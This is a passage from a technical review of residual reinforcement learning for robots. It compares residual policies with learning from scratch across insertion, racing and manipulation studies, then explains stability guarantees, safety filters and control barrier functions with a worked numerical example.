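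Expert Explore also explores differently from a residual. During residual training, the controller acts at every step with a correction added, so early trials look much like the controller's own. In Expert Explore, other actions repeatedly interrupt the controller. If one step in ten is random, and each random step has a 50 per cent chance of making the robot drop the hook, the robot will hold on for 50 steps in only about 8 per cent of trials. Silver and colleagues suspect that Expert Explore failed because the controller dropped the hook so often, which is a problem with exploration. The noisy hook result could therefore mean that Expert Explore is a poor way to use a controller for a long task.

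*DreamVLA* (2026) tests more closely whether corrections are easier to learn. In its simulation, a trained motion controller called SONIC moves a humanoid. One policy learned to correct the commands for a planned motion, and another learned to issue complete commands to SONIC. After 3,000 training iterations each, the correcting policy succeeded more often. Without correction, the planned motion never picked up an object. SONIC controlled the body in both cases, so basic motor control cannot explain the difference. But small corrections keep early trials close to the planned motion, so a better start and better exploration remain possible explanations here too.

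### Plugging in connectors

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks* (Schoettler, Nair and colleagues, 2019) reports the widest early comparison on a real robot. A Sawyer arm had to insert a USB plug, a D-Sub plug with several pins, and a waterproof Model-E connector. The Model-E was the hardest because it has several edges and grooves to line up and needs a strong downward push. The base was a proportional controller that centred the plug above the socket and pushed it down.

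In the main experiment, the learned policy received only a 32-by-32-pixel grey camera image. Its reward measured how closely that image matched a picture of the plugged-in connector. Schoettler and colleagues also tested learning with demonstrations that a person gave using a joystick. This method added a term to TD3's training that pulled the policy towards the person's actions.

They tested each trained policy 25 times with the socket exactly where the robot expected it, and 25 times with an error of 1 millimetre in the expected position. The table gives the percentage of successes, with the exact position first:

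| Method | USB | D-Sub | Model-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 100 / 60 | 100 / 44 | 52 / 24 |
| From scratch, SAC | 36 / 32 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| From scratch, TD3 | 28 / 28 | 12 / 12 | 0 / 0 |
| Demonstrations, TD3 | 88 / 60 | 52 / 52 | 20 / 20 |
| Residual, SAC | 100 / 80 | 100 / 64 | 100 / 76 |
| Residual, TD3 | 0 / 0 | 52 / 52 | 0 / 0 |

The residual with SAC was at least as good as every other method in every column, and it did far better than learning from scratch. The policy trained from scratch sometimes exploited the reward by lowering the plug in front of or behind the socket, where the camera image looked similar. The base controller prevented this by holding the plug in place horizontally.

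The residual convincingly improved on the controller alone only for the Model-E connector. With an exact position, the controller already plugged in the USB and D-Sub connectors every time. With a 1-millimetre error, adding the residual raised the number of successes in 25 trials from 15 to 20 for USB and from 11 to 16 for D-Sub, differences that could easily be due to chance. For Model-E, successes rose from 13 to 25 with an exact position and from 6 to 19 with the error. Engineers often deal with small position errors by adding a search movement, such as a small spiral that continues until the plug drops in, but the comparison did not include one.

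Residual learning can also make a controller worse. In the bottom row of the table, the controller alone plugged in the USB connector every time, but the policy trained with TD3 on top of it never did. Schoettler and colleagues describe SAC and TD3 as comparable when combined with the residual method, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. They observe that TD3 tended to choose actions at the edge of the allowed range, and such large corrections could easily override the controller.

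The choice of algorithm also complicates the comparison with demonstrations. The demonstration method used TD3, while the successful residual used SAC. When both use TD3, demonstrations do better on USB and Model-E and equally well on D-Sub. With a different reward, based on whether the USB plug made an electrical connection, both methods with TD3 succeeded every time at the exact position and about a third of the time with the error. The experiment shows that a controller and SAC work well together, but not that a controller helps a learning algorithm more than a few demonstrations do.

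### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments with both baselines mostly support the early finding that a residual learns better than a policy trained from scratch. Their results are less favourable on how well the residual preserves what the controller could already do.

In *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026) trained each method in ten runs of 3 million steps on two simulated tasks. In one, an underwater vehicle had to reach a target without passing through a contaminated zone. In the other, a wheeled robot had to catch a moving treasure and then drive to a goal. Each task came with a simple controller that always reached the goal but ignored the zone or the treasure.

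| Method | Vehicle reaches goal | Depth into zone | Robot reaches goal | Robot gets treasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 100% | 0.54 | 100% | 17% |
| From scratch, TD3 | 76% | 0.015 | 32% | 100% |
| Residual, TD3 | 96% | 0.021 | 76% | 99% |
| From scratch, SAC | 90% | 0.007 | 11% | 100% |
| Residual, SAC | 99% | 0.012 | 67% | 99% |

In the treasure task, the residual learned what the controller lacked, but the robot became worse at reaching the goal, missing it in a quarter to a third of its trials. The reward partly explains this. Catching the treasure earned 50 points, while reaching the goal earned nothing directly and only stopped a penalty for distance. A residual algorithm maximises the reward, so it won't necessarily preserve a strength of the controller that the reward barely measures.

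For the underwater vehicle, residual learning's main advantage over learning from scratch was reliability. SAC's 90 per cent average had a standard deviation of 29 points across runs, as would happen if nine runs succeeded and one failed almost completely. The residual's standard deviation was about 1 point. Both methods kept the vehicle almost entirely out of the contaminated zone, though learning from scratch was slightly better at this.

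Bolychev and colleagues tested their own method, which switches between the controller and a learned policy during training, then removes the controller. The method reached the goal in 94 per cent of treasure trials with TD3 and 85 per cent with SAC. They chose tasks that suited their method and left both algorithms at their default settings, so a carefully tuned residual might have done better.

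*HandelBot* (Xie, Qi and Sadigh, 2026) trained a piano-playing policy in simulation, recorded its finger movements and replayed them on two real robot hands. The replay often hit the wrong keys. Learning from scratch on the real piano, for 30 minutes to an hour per song, matched or beat the replay on many of the five songs. Training a residual on top of the replay did better than either. The best results came from improving the base first, using a hand-written rule to shift the recorded finger movements towards the correct keys, and then training a residual.

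Xie and colleagues evaluated the learning methods after every 20 practice runs and reported the best score, averaged over five performances. This favours the learning methods over the fixed replay, but it doesn't favour either the residual or learning from scratch over the other. A script moved the arms in every case, so even the policy trained "from scratch" only had to learn to move the fingers.

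*Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) reports a similar result for a small racing car that learned on a real track, with residuals on three different steering controllers. Every residual beat its own controller's lap time within about 20 minutes. With the best controller, the fastest lap fell from 10.41 to 9.26 seconds, or 11 per cent. A policy trained from scratch improved a lot in its first 20 minutes but did not match the best controller on one battery charge. Fastest laps can overstate performance, since one lucky lap can set the record.

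A better controller can outperform a mediocre one with a residual. In *RLPP* (2025), another racing project, a residual trained in simulation cut a simple controller's fastest real-world lap time by 6.37 per cent. The combination also beat TC-Driver, an existing learned controller. But the improvement closed only about half of the gap to the best model-based controllers, which had no residual.

A residual can also need less data than learning from scratch but take longer to train. In *Residual MPC*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated humanoid to walk by adding a residual to a controller that plans ahead at every step. The residual needed fewer samples and earned a higher reward than learning from scratch, but 1,000 training iterations took three to four hours instead of about 30 minutes, because the computer had to run the planner for every simulated robot. When simulated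 trials run quickly and the controller is slow, learning from scratch may finish first.

Occasionally, even after training, a system performs worse with the learned correction than with the base controller alone. In *A New Quaternion-Joint Cable-Driven Redundant Manipulator Configuration and its Control*, the cable-driven arm trained for 50 million steps, or about five and a half hours. Its average position error fell by 32 per cent compared with the random corrections it started with, but the arm was still less accurate than it was without any correction.

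## Does a stable controller keep the combined system stable?

A stable base controller does not guarantee that the combined system is stable, although papers on residual reinforcement learning often imply that it does. The stability argument Johannink and colleagues gave in 2018 covers only the controller acting alone. Once a learned correction is added, the machine's errors depend on both the controller and the correction. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that most residual methods do nothing to enforce stability.

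The running example is enough to show the problem. Without the push (d = 0), the system with its base controller is

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + r(t)

Suppose the learned residual is proportional to the error, r = kx. Then x(t+1) = (0.5 + k)x(t), and the error shrinks to zero only if k is between −1.5 and 0.5. At k = 0.5 the error stays constant, and at k = 0.6 it grows by 10 per cent a step.

Growing errors earn low rewards, so training discourages instability, but only if the trials are long enough for the errors to noticeably reduce the return. At k = 0.51, the error grows by 1 per cent a step. An error of 0.01 reaches only 0.016 after 50 steps, which would hardly affect the return. After 1,000 steps, it reaches about 210.

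### What a limit on the residual guarantees

Many residual methods limit the size of the correction. If r always lies between −b and b, the worst it can do is push away from the target at full strength, so

|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(t)| + b

Therefore, x eventually stays within 2b of the target, or within 0.2 when b = 0.1, even if the critic is wrong or the policy outputs random numbers. This makes a residual bound useful during exploration.

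With the push of 0.2 restored, the long-run limit on the error becomes 2(b + 0.2), where b is the bound on the residual. A bound of 0.3 is large enough for the residual to cancel the push, but a bad residual could then hold the error at 1.0, compared with 0.4 for the controller alone.

Bounding r also doesn't guarantee that x returns to zero. Suppose d = 0 again and r = 0.1 tanh(10x), whose magnitude never exceeds 0.1. Near zero, r is approximately x, which drives x away from zero. Further out, r levels off, and x settles at about 0.19 or −0.19.

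Control engineers call this property input-to-state stability. The long-run error has a bound that depends on the size of the input to the system, and the bound falls to zero as the input does. In the example, the bound is twice the size of the input.

The factor of two holds everywhere only because the base controller halves the error everywhere, which a real motor with limited output may not be able to do. For example, a different machine that follows x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t) drifts away from its target if left alone. Suppose its motor can deliver at most 1 in either direction. The controller u = −x gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), as before, as long as x is no larger than 1, but beyond x = 2 even full power cannot bring the machine back. Starting from x = 0, a constant residual of 1.1 moves x past 2 in four steps, and after that the error grows without limit. For such a machine, a residual bound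 guarantees stability only if it is small enough to keep the state in the region where the base controller works.

### The small-gain test

Limiting how strongly the residual reacts to the error can guarantee that the error dies away completely. The standard tool is the small-gain theorem, which treats the system as a loop with two parts. One part is the machine with its base controller, which turns a residual into an error. A constant residual of 1 produces an error of 2, so this part's gain is 2. The other part is the learned policy, which turns an error into a residual with a gain of |k|. Each trip around the loop multiplies the error by at most 2|k|. If 2|k| is less than 1, the error shrinks to zero over repeated trips, so the theorem guarantees stability for every residual with |k| below 0.5.

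A neural network's gain is its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. The test covers every network whose constant is below the limit, so it still holds as training changes the weights, provided the constant stays below the limit.

The test is safe but conservative:

| k | Next error | Stable? | Passes the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.1x | No | No |
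| 0.4 | 0.9x | Yes | Yes |
| −0.4 | 0.1x | Yes | Yes |
| −0.5 | 0 | Yes | No |
| −1 | −0.5x | Yes | No |

The residual with k = −0.5 fails the test even though it removes the error in one step, which no other residual can improve on. The test uses only the size of the gain, so it does not distinguish a residual that helps the controller from one that works against it.

This caution is useful where cameras or networks delay measurements, because some of the residuals the test rejects would keep the error from settling. If the residual acts on a measurement that is one step old, k = −1 gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) − x(t−1), and the error oscillates forever. With |k| below 0.5, the system stays stable however old the residual's measurements are.

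Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, developed a less conservative test. They set separate lower and upper limits on how each output of the policy may change with each input, so the test takes the sign of the reaction into account. In the running example, slopes between −1.4 and 0.4 multiply the error by at most 0.9 in size, and this range includes both of the stable residuals that the small-gain test rejects. For larger systems, a computer solves a convex optimisation problem to check whether a given set of limits is enough to guarantee stability. The certificate remains valid during learning as long as the policy stays within the limits. The linear part of the system must already be stable, which a base controller can achieve. In two tasks, formation flying and power-grid frequency regulation, Jin and Lavaei found that policies could perform well within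 the limits.

### A bound that grows with the error

A more flexible approach allows large corrections when the error is large and only small ones near the target. The usual way to justify such a rule is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and lower after every step. If such a function exists, the system is stable.

For the running example, V = x² works. With no push, the controller alone reduces V to a quarter of its value at each step. With a residual, the next value is (0.5x + r)², which is certain to be lower than x² if |r| is less than 0.5|x|. If an unknown push of up to 0.2 also acts, the residual has to leave room for it, so

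|r| ≤ 0.5|x| − 0.2

The right-hand side is zero at |x| = 0.4, and the residual must be zero wherever |x| ≤ 0.4. The base controller comes to rest at exactly 0.4, so under this rule the residual could bring the system there faster but could never remove the remaining offset, which is what it was added to do.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with a six-joint robot arm in *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation*. Their base controller combines model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions with a model and executes the first, with a disturbance observer. The observer compares the torque that the measured motion should have required with the torque that the controller commanded, and cancels the difference. In the running example, such an observer would find the push of 0.2 and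 cancel it without any learning. On the real arm, the observer has to filter out sensor noise, so it misses disturbances faster than about 1.8 cycles per second. The residual policy learns to cancel what the observer misses.

The planner assigns a cost to each state, and Kim and colleagues use this cost as their Lyapunov function. They derive the following limit on the residual torque:

limit = (c/γ)(‖x‖² − R²), or zero if ‖x‖ is below R

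Here ‖x‖ combines the errors in the joints' angles and speeds, c measures how strongly the controller reduces the cost, and γ measures how much a disturbance can raise it. R is the radius within which the error should settle. If the assumptions hold, the cost cannot rise while ‖x‖ is greater than R, whatever the policy does.

With Kim and colleagues' values (c = 9.65, γ = 2.02, R = 0.05), the residual is limited to about 0.04 newton-metres at a typical error of 0.1, but the disturbances it has to cancel can reach a newton-metre or more. They acknowledge that the exact limit would hardly ever let the learned policy act, so they multiplied the limit by 3.5 and capped the result at 3 newton-metres.

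That makes the guarantee much weaker. By their formula, the radius within which the error must settle grows from 0.05 to about 0.79. The formula also allows only about 0.012 newton-metres for the disturbance that the observer misses, and they note that the error can settle further out when the real disturbance exceeds this. The values of c and γ are percentiles from simulated runs, so the controller's pull was weaker than c in about a tenth of the samples. Finally, they assume that a region exists in which the planning cost behaves well, because computing one for a six-joint arm is intractable. The limit is a sensible engineering choice, but its proof depends on these conditions.

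The arm did become more accurate. Kim and colleagues trained the policy in simulation and tested it, without further training, on the real arm under oscillating disturbances and with a 500-gram weight attached. Over ten trials each, the average error fell from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres on circular paths (27.8 per cent) and from 27.8 to 23.1 millimetres on figure-eights (16.7 per cent). The policy also reduced the path error by 38 per cent when a mechanism shook the arm's base, which had never happened in training.

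These trials compared the arm with and without the residual but did not vary the limit, so they are evidence about accuracy. The evidence about stability comes from simulation, where Kim and colleagues replaced the trained policy with one that always pushed as hard as possible in the same direction as the disturbance. The error stayed within the theoretical bound with the limit, but grew far beyond that of the base controller without it. The limit also helped training. Without it, the reward collapsed at one point and took tens of iterations to recover, and the final policy was less accurate.

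### Learning the certificate as well

Finding a Lyapunov function by hand is difficult for a machine with many joints. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, train a neural network to provide one. They build the network so that its output V is positive away from the target, whatever the network's weights. V must also fall over time, and for that they rely on training and a filter.

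At each step, the filter checks whether the proposed torque would make V fall fast enough. If not, it makes the smallest change to the torque that satisfies the condition. In the running example with V = x² and no push, suppose the error has to shrink by at least 10 per cent a step. At x = 1 the filter accepts any residual between −1.4 and 0.4. It would cut a proposed +0.8 to +0.4 but leave −0.5 or −1 unchanged, so it avoids the main weakness of the small-gain test. For a robot arm, the rate at which V changes depends linearly on the torque, so a short formula gives the corrected torque without optimisation while the arm runs.

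The filter needs a model of the machine to predict whether V will fall. Suppose the model leaves out the push of 0.2. At x = 0.3, the filter would accept r = 0.12 because it predicts a next error of 0.27, but the actual next error would be 0.47. Cirrincione and Fagiolini prove that the error still decays exponentially if the filter adds a safety margin that covers the worst possible model error.

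They tested the method in simulation on an arm with two joints, where the base was an adaptive controller that adjusts its estimates of the arm's parameters as it runs. The table gives the tracking error in radians for different loads, first for the base controller alone and then with the residual and filter:

| Load | Normal friction | Five times the friction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 0.500 / 22.103 | 0.465 / 0.584 |
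| 0.2 kg | 0.418 / 3.602 | 0.400 / 0.917 |
| 0.4 kg | 0.416 / 0.194 | 0.405 / 0.209 |
| 0.6 kg | 0.459 / 0.491 | 0.450 / 0.389 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.575 / 0.723 | 0.544 / 0.748 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.689 / 0.879 | 0.646 / 0.861 |

The learned system halved the base controller's error at 0.4 kg, close to the loads it had learned best, but did worse than the base controller at most other loads. With no load and normal friction, its average error was 22 radians, or three and a half full turns of a joint. (For 0.2 kg with high friction, the paper's text gives an error of 0.272, which contradicts its table.)

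An error of that size is hard to reconcile with a proof of exponential stability. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute it partly to the filter. In states where the torque has almost no influence on V, the formula divides by a number close to zero and produces a huge correction. Switching the filter off in those states reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, so they suspect the policy contributes too.

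The safety margin also increased the error. In a separate test at 0.4 kg with normal friction, the residual without a filter reduced the error by 5 per cent, and the learned filter without a margin reduced it by 41 per cent. With the margin, the error was 6 per cent higher than the base controller's. The proof for an imperfect model therefore does not cover the version that performed best. The filter also seems to have done more than block bad actions, since most of the improvement appeared only when it was on.

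When the filter intervenes, the machine executes a different action from the one the policy chose, so it matters how often this happens. On a two-joint arm with no friction or load, the filter was active about 9 per cent of the time. On a simulated seven-joint arm, it was active 36 per cent of the time when training started from scratch and about 70 per cent when training resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Resuming with nine variants of the reward and conditions made almost no difference.

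Arm size cannot explain why the filtering figure was 70 per cent rather than 36, because the same seven-joint arm produced both. Cirrincione and Fagiolini attribute the higher figure to the certificate, which they say adapts to whatever policy generated its training data and then penalises departures from that policy. They recommend retraining it whenever the task or reward changes. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, by the same pair, at first treats the 70 per cent figure as a problem of scale, but later attributes it to a training process that set the policy and filter against each other. The rise from 9 to 36 per cent might still reflect the larger arm, but the seven-joint tests also added friction and loads and used a different base controller.

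On the seven-joint arm, tracking was 1.7 per cent worse with the learned correction than with the base controller alone. The base controller had access to the simulator's exact model, so there was little left to correct.

Checking the certificate also becomes harder as more numbers are needed to describe the machine's state. Cirrincione and Fagiolini test it on sampled states and derive a limit on how badly it could fail between them. Halving the sampling error in this limit takes roughly 4,000 times as many samples for a state with 10 numbers, and more than 100 billion times as many for the seven-joint arm, whose state has 35. They accept that the limit has no practical use for states with more than 10 numbers.

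### Reacting only to prediction errors

A residual can destabilise a system because it changes the error, which in turn changes the residual. Barbara and colleagues break this loop by giving the learned part only the difference between each measurement and the prediction of a model run alongside the machine. They call this difference a surprise.

In the running example, the model predicts that the next error will be 0.5x + r. If the model is correct apart from the push, the surprise is

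x(t+1) − [0.5x(t) + r(t)] = d

The prediction already includes the residual, so the residual does not appear in the result. The learned part therefore cannot change its own input, however strongly it reacts.

Suppose a single knock moves the machine from 0 to 1, and compare an ordinary residual, r = 0.8x, with one that is 0.8 times the surprise:

| Steps after the knock | Reacting to the error | Reacting to the surprise |
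|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 13.79 | 0.003 |

Both residuals apply the same wrong correction on the first step. The ordinary residual then keeps responding to the error it has made worse. The surprise-based residual drops to zero because the system behaves as predicted after the knock, and the base controller removes the error. With a better factor, the surprise-based residual also corrects for the constant push. If the factor is −1, the residual is −0.2 and the system returns to zero.

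This design is a version of the Youla parameterisation, a classical result in control theory. For linear systems, a controller can be written in this form with a stable learned part if and only if it keeps the system stable. The design therefore still allows both of the stable residuals that failed the small-gain test. With r = −0.5x, the error at each step equals the latest surprise, so the residual is −0.5 times that surprise. With r = −x, the residual also depends on earlier surprises, with weights that halve at each step back. Writing r = 0.8x in this form would need weights that grow by 30 per cent at each step back, which a stable learned part cannot have.

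Barbara and colleagues use a recurrent equilibrium network as the learned part. Its structure keeps its response stable for any weights, so an ordinary training algorithm can change them freely. They tested it on three simulated tasks, and trained it by differentiating through the simulation's equations instead of by trial and error.

In one task, the reward penalised only motor effort, so doing nothing would have earned the highest reward but made the system unstable. The new design reduced motor effort, and the system stayed stable.

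Another was a textbook problem in which the best controller is only just stable, so good and unstable policies lie close together. Barbara and colleagues also trained an ordinary residual on it with the same type of network. Some of its policies became unstable during training. Others did better than the base controller for the length of a training run but diverged when the run continued, as with k = 0.51 above. The design that reacts to surprises came close to the best possible result and stayed stable in long runs.

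In the last task, a cart had to balance a pole whose mass varied from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. An ordinary residual with a different recurrent network worked well at most masses, but with a light pole it diverged soon after the length of a training run had passed. The new design was stable over the whole range.

This task also shows how much the small-gain test can limit performance in practice. Because the pole's mass was uncertain, both designs needed a limit on the learned part's gain to guarantee stability. In the settings that Barbara and colleagues report, the limit was more than 200 times tighter for the ordinary residual, whose network reacted to measurements, than for the design whose network reacted to prediction errors. With this guarantee, the ordinary residual performed far worse.

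### When the predictions are wrong

The guarantee is strongest when the model is exact and the sensors measure the whole state. If the system is nonlinear and the model has to estimate its state, an unknown disturbance can bring the loop back. Barbara and colleagues demonstrate this with

x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w

where w is a disturbance that the model does not include. The model runs its own copy of the system without correcting it from measurements. With a constant w of 2, the surprise tends towards 4 while the real and predicted states are both positive, and towards 1.33 while both are negative. A strong enough control can change those signs, so it can change the surprise that it reacts to. In their simulation, two runs with the same disturbance but different starting points never came together.

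The state still cannot grow without limit. In the long run the surprise is at most 4 whatever the control does, so the learned part has a bounded input and gives a bounded output. Barbara and colleagues prove more generally that the system stays within a band around its undisturbed path, whose width depends on the size of the disturbance. This guarantee is weaker than returning to a single path, and the band can be wide. In the example, the learned part can respond to a surprise of 4 with a control of −17.5.

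An inaccurate model has a similar effect. Suppose the motor in the running example is 20 per cent stronger than the model assumes. Without a push, the true next error is 0.4x + 1.2r, while the model predicts 0.5x + r. The surprise is the difference, −0.1x + 0.2r, which depends on the residual r. If the residual is a constant times the surprise, the system is stable only when that constant is between −3.5 and 5, whereas with an exact model it is stable for any constant.

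*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) analyses this case for a closely related design, in which the learned part reacts to disturbances that it reconstructs with a model. The paper shows that limiting the learned part's gain preserves stability when the model is wrong, and that the limit disappears as the model improves. Stability does not depend on finishing training, so an engineer can stop training at any point and use the result.

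The design therefore suits machines that engineers can model well. It helps less with contact tasks, such as inserting a plug or pushing a block, because engineers lack a good model of them. Prediction errors in these tasks would be large and would depend on the robot's own actions. The experiments by Barbara and colleagues don't involve contact, and Kim and colleagues leave contact tasks to future work.

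### Restricting the weights during training

Another option is to check each update of the network before accepting it. In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025) start with a residual network that outputs zero and a base controller with a known Lyapunov function, so the combined controller is stable at first. They require every later version of it to reduce the Lyapunov function by at least a set fraction of the decrease that the base controller guarantees.

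After each training step, the algorithm runs the new policy in a set of test scenarios and measures how close it comes to breaking the requirement. It uses these results and those from recent updates to estimate which changes to the weights are acceptable, then replaces the proposed change with the nearest acceptable one. In the running example, if a training step would raise k from 0.3 to 0.7, the algorithm might raise it only to 0.45. It then tests the adjusted policy and makes its estimate more cautious if the policy fails. The residual switches off close to the target, and the base controller acts alone.

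This method adds no calculation while the machine runs and, unlike a filter, does not change the policy's actions. In a simple simulated task where the network had to imitate a malicious expert, the method rejected the harmful updates. However, the stability proof requires the Lyapunov function to fall from every state in the region, and the algorithm checks only selected scenarios. An unstable policy could therefore pass if none of those scenarios reveals the instability. Cao and colleagues describe checking selected scenarios as a practical substitute for exhaustive checking.

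### A stable system can still hit an obstacle

A stable system can still be unsafe, because stability concerns where the system ends up and safety often depends on the path it takes. Suppose the running example has a wall at x = −0.2, and the machine starts at x = 1 with no push. With the base controller alone, x goes to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and never crosses zero. Adding the residual r = −x takes x to −0.5 on the first step, so the machine hits the wall. Without the wall, both paths would earn the same reward of −x², and V = x² would fall equally fast, so neither the reward nor the stability proof distinguishes the two controllers.

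A stability guarantee offers some protection. If V falls at every step, x can never be further from the target than it was at the start, so a machine that starts within 0.2 of the target will not reach the wall. But this protection requires the whole region that the guarantee allows to be free of obstacles, and the practical methods tend to enlarge that region, as Kim and colleagues did when they relaxed their limit. A system can also be safe without being stable. For example, a machine that stops at x = 1 never hits the wall but also never returns to its target.

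Stability and safety are easy to confuse because some papers use "safety" for both. Cirrincione and Fagiolini call their filter a safety filter, but it enforces a steady decrease in tracking error, as measured by V, and doesn't account for walls or people. Keeping a machine out of a forbidden area requires a condition on the area itself, such as a barrier function, which limits how fast the machine may approach the edge.

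## How does it differ from learning a safe action directly?

Engineers can make a learning machine respect a safety rule in three ways. They can train one policy to act safely by itself, penalizing it when it breaks the rule. They can keep a base controller and train a residual. Or they can let a learned policy propose complete actions and have a designed safety filter change any proposal that would break the rule.

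Suppose there is no push in the running example (d = 0), the machine is at x = 0.9, and x must stay at or below 1. An untrained policy that controls the machine directly might choose u = 0.3. This moves the machine to 1.2, past the limit, and the policy learns from the penalty.

If 0.3 is a residual instead, the base controller adds −0.45 and the machine moves to 0.75. A residual of 0.6 would take it to 1.05. Here a residual of up to 0.55 would obey the rule, but the base controller doesn't check the sum. Limiting the residual to 0.5 would be enough in this example, because x is at most 1, the controller halves it, and the residual then adds at most 0.5.

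When x = 0.9, the constraint x + u ≤ 1 limits the action u to at most 0.1. A filter cuts the proposed action from 0.3 to 0.1, and the machine stops at exactly 1.

Residuals and filters are easy to confuse, because in both cases the machine may execute the sum of a designed term and a learned one. They differ in the order of calculation:

residual: u = base(x) + r(x)

filter: u = a(x) + c(x, a(x))

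The base controller computes its action without using the residual r. The filter computes its correction c from the proposed action a, so it can guarantee some property of the action the machine executes.

| Design | What produces the executed action | Where the safety knowledge sits | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | The learned policy | In the penalty or cost | The machine breaks the rule and learns from it | Violations are usually rarer, with no guarantee for a single run |
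| Residual | The sum of base action and residual | In the base controller and the residual bound | Behaviour starts at the controller's level, but the sum can break the rule | The same, unless a bound or proof covers the sum |
| Safety filter | The filter, starting from the learned proposal | In the filter's model and rule | The rule holds at every step if the model is right | The rule holds while the filter stays in place |

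### Learning from violations

The simplest way to learn safety directly is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation, but the designer has to guess how large it should be. Constrained reinforcement learning asks for a limit instead. It counts violations as a separate cost and looks for the policy π that solves

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ b

where R is the expected return, C is the expected total cost and b is the budget.

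A common way to solve this is the multiplier method. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise R(π) − λ[C(π) − b], where λ is the current price of a violation. After each round it updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + step × [C(π) − b])

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls when it is under.

Suppose the target in the running example moves to 1.2, so that the reward now pulls the machine past the limit of 1. The policy chooses the next position x, the reward is −(x − 1.2)², the cost is the distance beyond 1, and the budget is zero. For a given λ, the best position is 1.2 − λ/2, as long as that is not below 1. With a step of 1, the method gives:

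| Round | Price λ | Chosen position | Distance over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.200 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 1.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.300 | 1.050 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.350 | 1.025 | 0.025 |

The penalty approaches 0.4 and the position approaches the limit. A fixed penalty of 0.2 would have left the machine at 1.1. But the policy violates the limit in every round, because the penalty rises only when there is a violation.

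The budget also limits only the average violation across runs, so a single run can exceed it. Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, used a standard setting that allows an average of 25 steps of violation per 2,000-step episode. A policy that broke the rule throughout one episode in 80, and never in the other 79, would stay within that budget. Some variants limit violations at each step or control the worst outcomes, but Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, point out that these too generally permit failures in individual runs. They argue that some failures are unacceptable at any rate above zero.

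### Control barrier functions

A filter needs a condition it can check at every step. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) took this condition from control barrier functions and called the method RL-CBF.

A barrier function h is zero or positive where the machine is safe and negative elsewhere. For the rule x ≤ 1, it can be h = 1 − x. At each step the filter requires

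h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts at zero or above, it can never become negative, so a machine that starts in the safe region stays there.

η sets how fast the machine may approach the edge. With η = 1, the machine may reach the edge in one step, so the largest action allowed at x = 0.9 is 0.1. With η = 0.5, h may fall by at most half in one step, from 0.1 to 0.05, so the largest action is 0.05. If the policy kept outputting 0.3, the machine would then move to 0.95, 0.975 and so on, without ever reaching 1.

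The safe region must be one the machine can stay in, which may be smaller than the region the rule permits. The earlier machine, which follows x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), has a motor too weak to bring it back from beyond x = 2. If x must stay at or below 3, the rule permits x = 2.5, but from there the machine moves to 2.75 and then to 3.125 even at full power. The barrier therefore has to be at x = 2. Cheng and colleagues assume that the designer supplies a valid region, and they acknowledge that computing one is difficult.

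Their filter adds the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. In the example, with η = 1, the correction to the proposed 0.3 is −0.2. They use only barriers that are linear in the state, and machines whose next state depends linearly on the action. Finding the correction is then a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly at each step. If the motor is too weak to satisfy the condition, the program allows a violation but applies a very large penalty to keep it as small as possible.

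Like the Lyapunov filter, this one can fail if its model leaves out the push of 0.2. It would then allow an action of 0.1, and the machine would move from 0.9 to 1.2. RL-CBF therefore learns the missing part of the model while it runs, using a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to data and estimates how uncertain the fit is. The filter accounts for the estimated push plus a margin, typically two standard deviations for 95 per cent confidence.

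Suppose the first estimate of the push is 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The filter must allow for a push of 0.4, so the largest action at x = 0.9 is −0.3. Once the estimate is 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the filter allows for 0.22 and the limit rises to −0.12. If the push were known to be exactly 0.2, the limit would be −0.1. The filter becomes less restrictive as data accumulate, but its guarantee holds only with the chosen probability.

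### How RL-CBF learns from its corrections

A filter can keep the machine safe and still misdirect the policy's training. In the example without a push, the policy proposes 0.3 and the machine executes 0.1. An ordinary algorithm then searches for improvements near 0.3, although 0.1 produced the observed result. If training lowers the proposal to 0.25, the filter cuts it to 0.1 again and the machine's behavior doesn't change. Cheng and colleagues describe a car whose policy proposes driving into an obstacle while the filter steers around it. The next update should start from the path around the obstacle rather than the proposed path into it.

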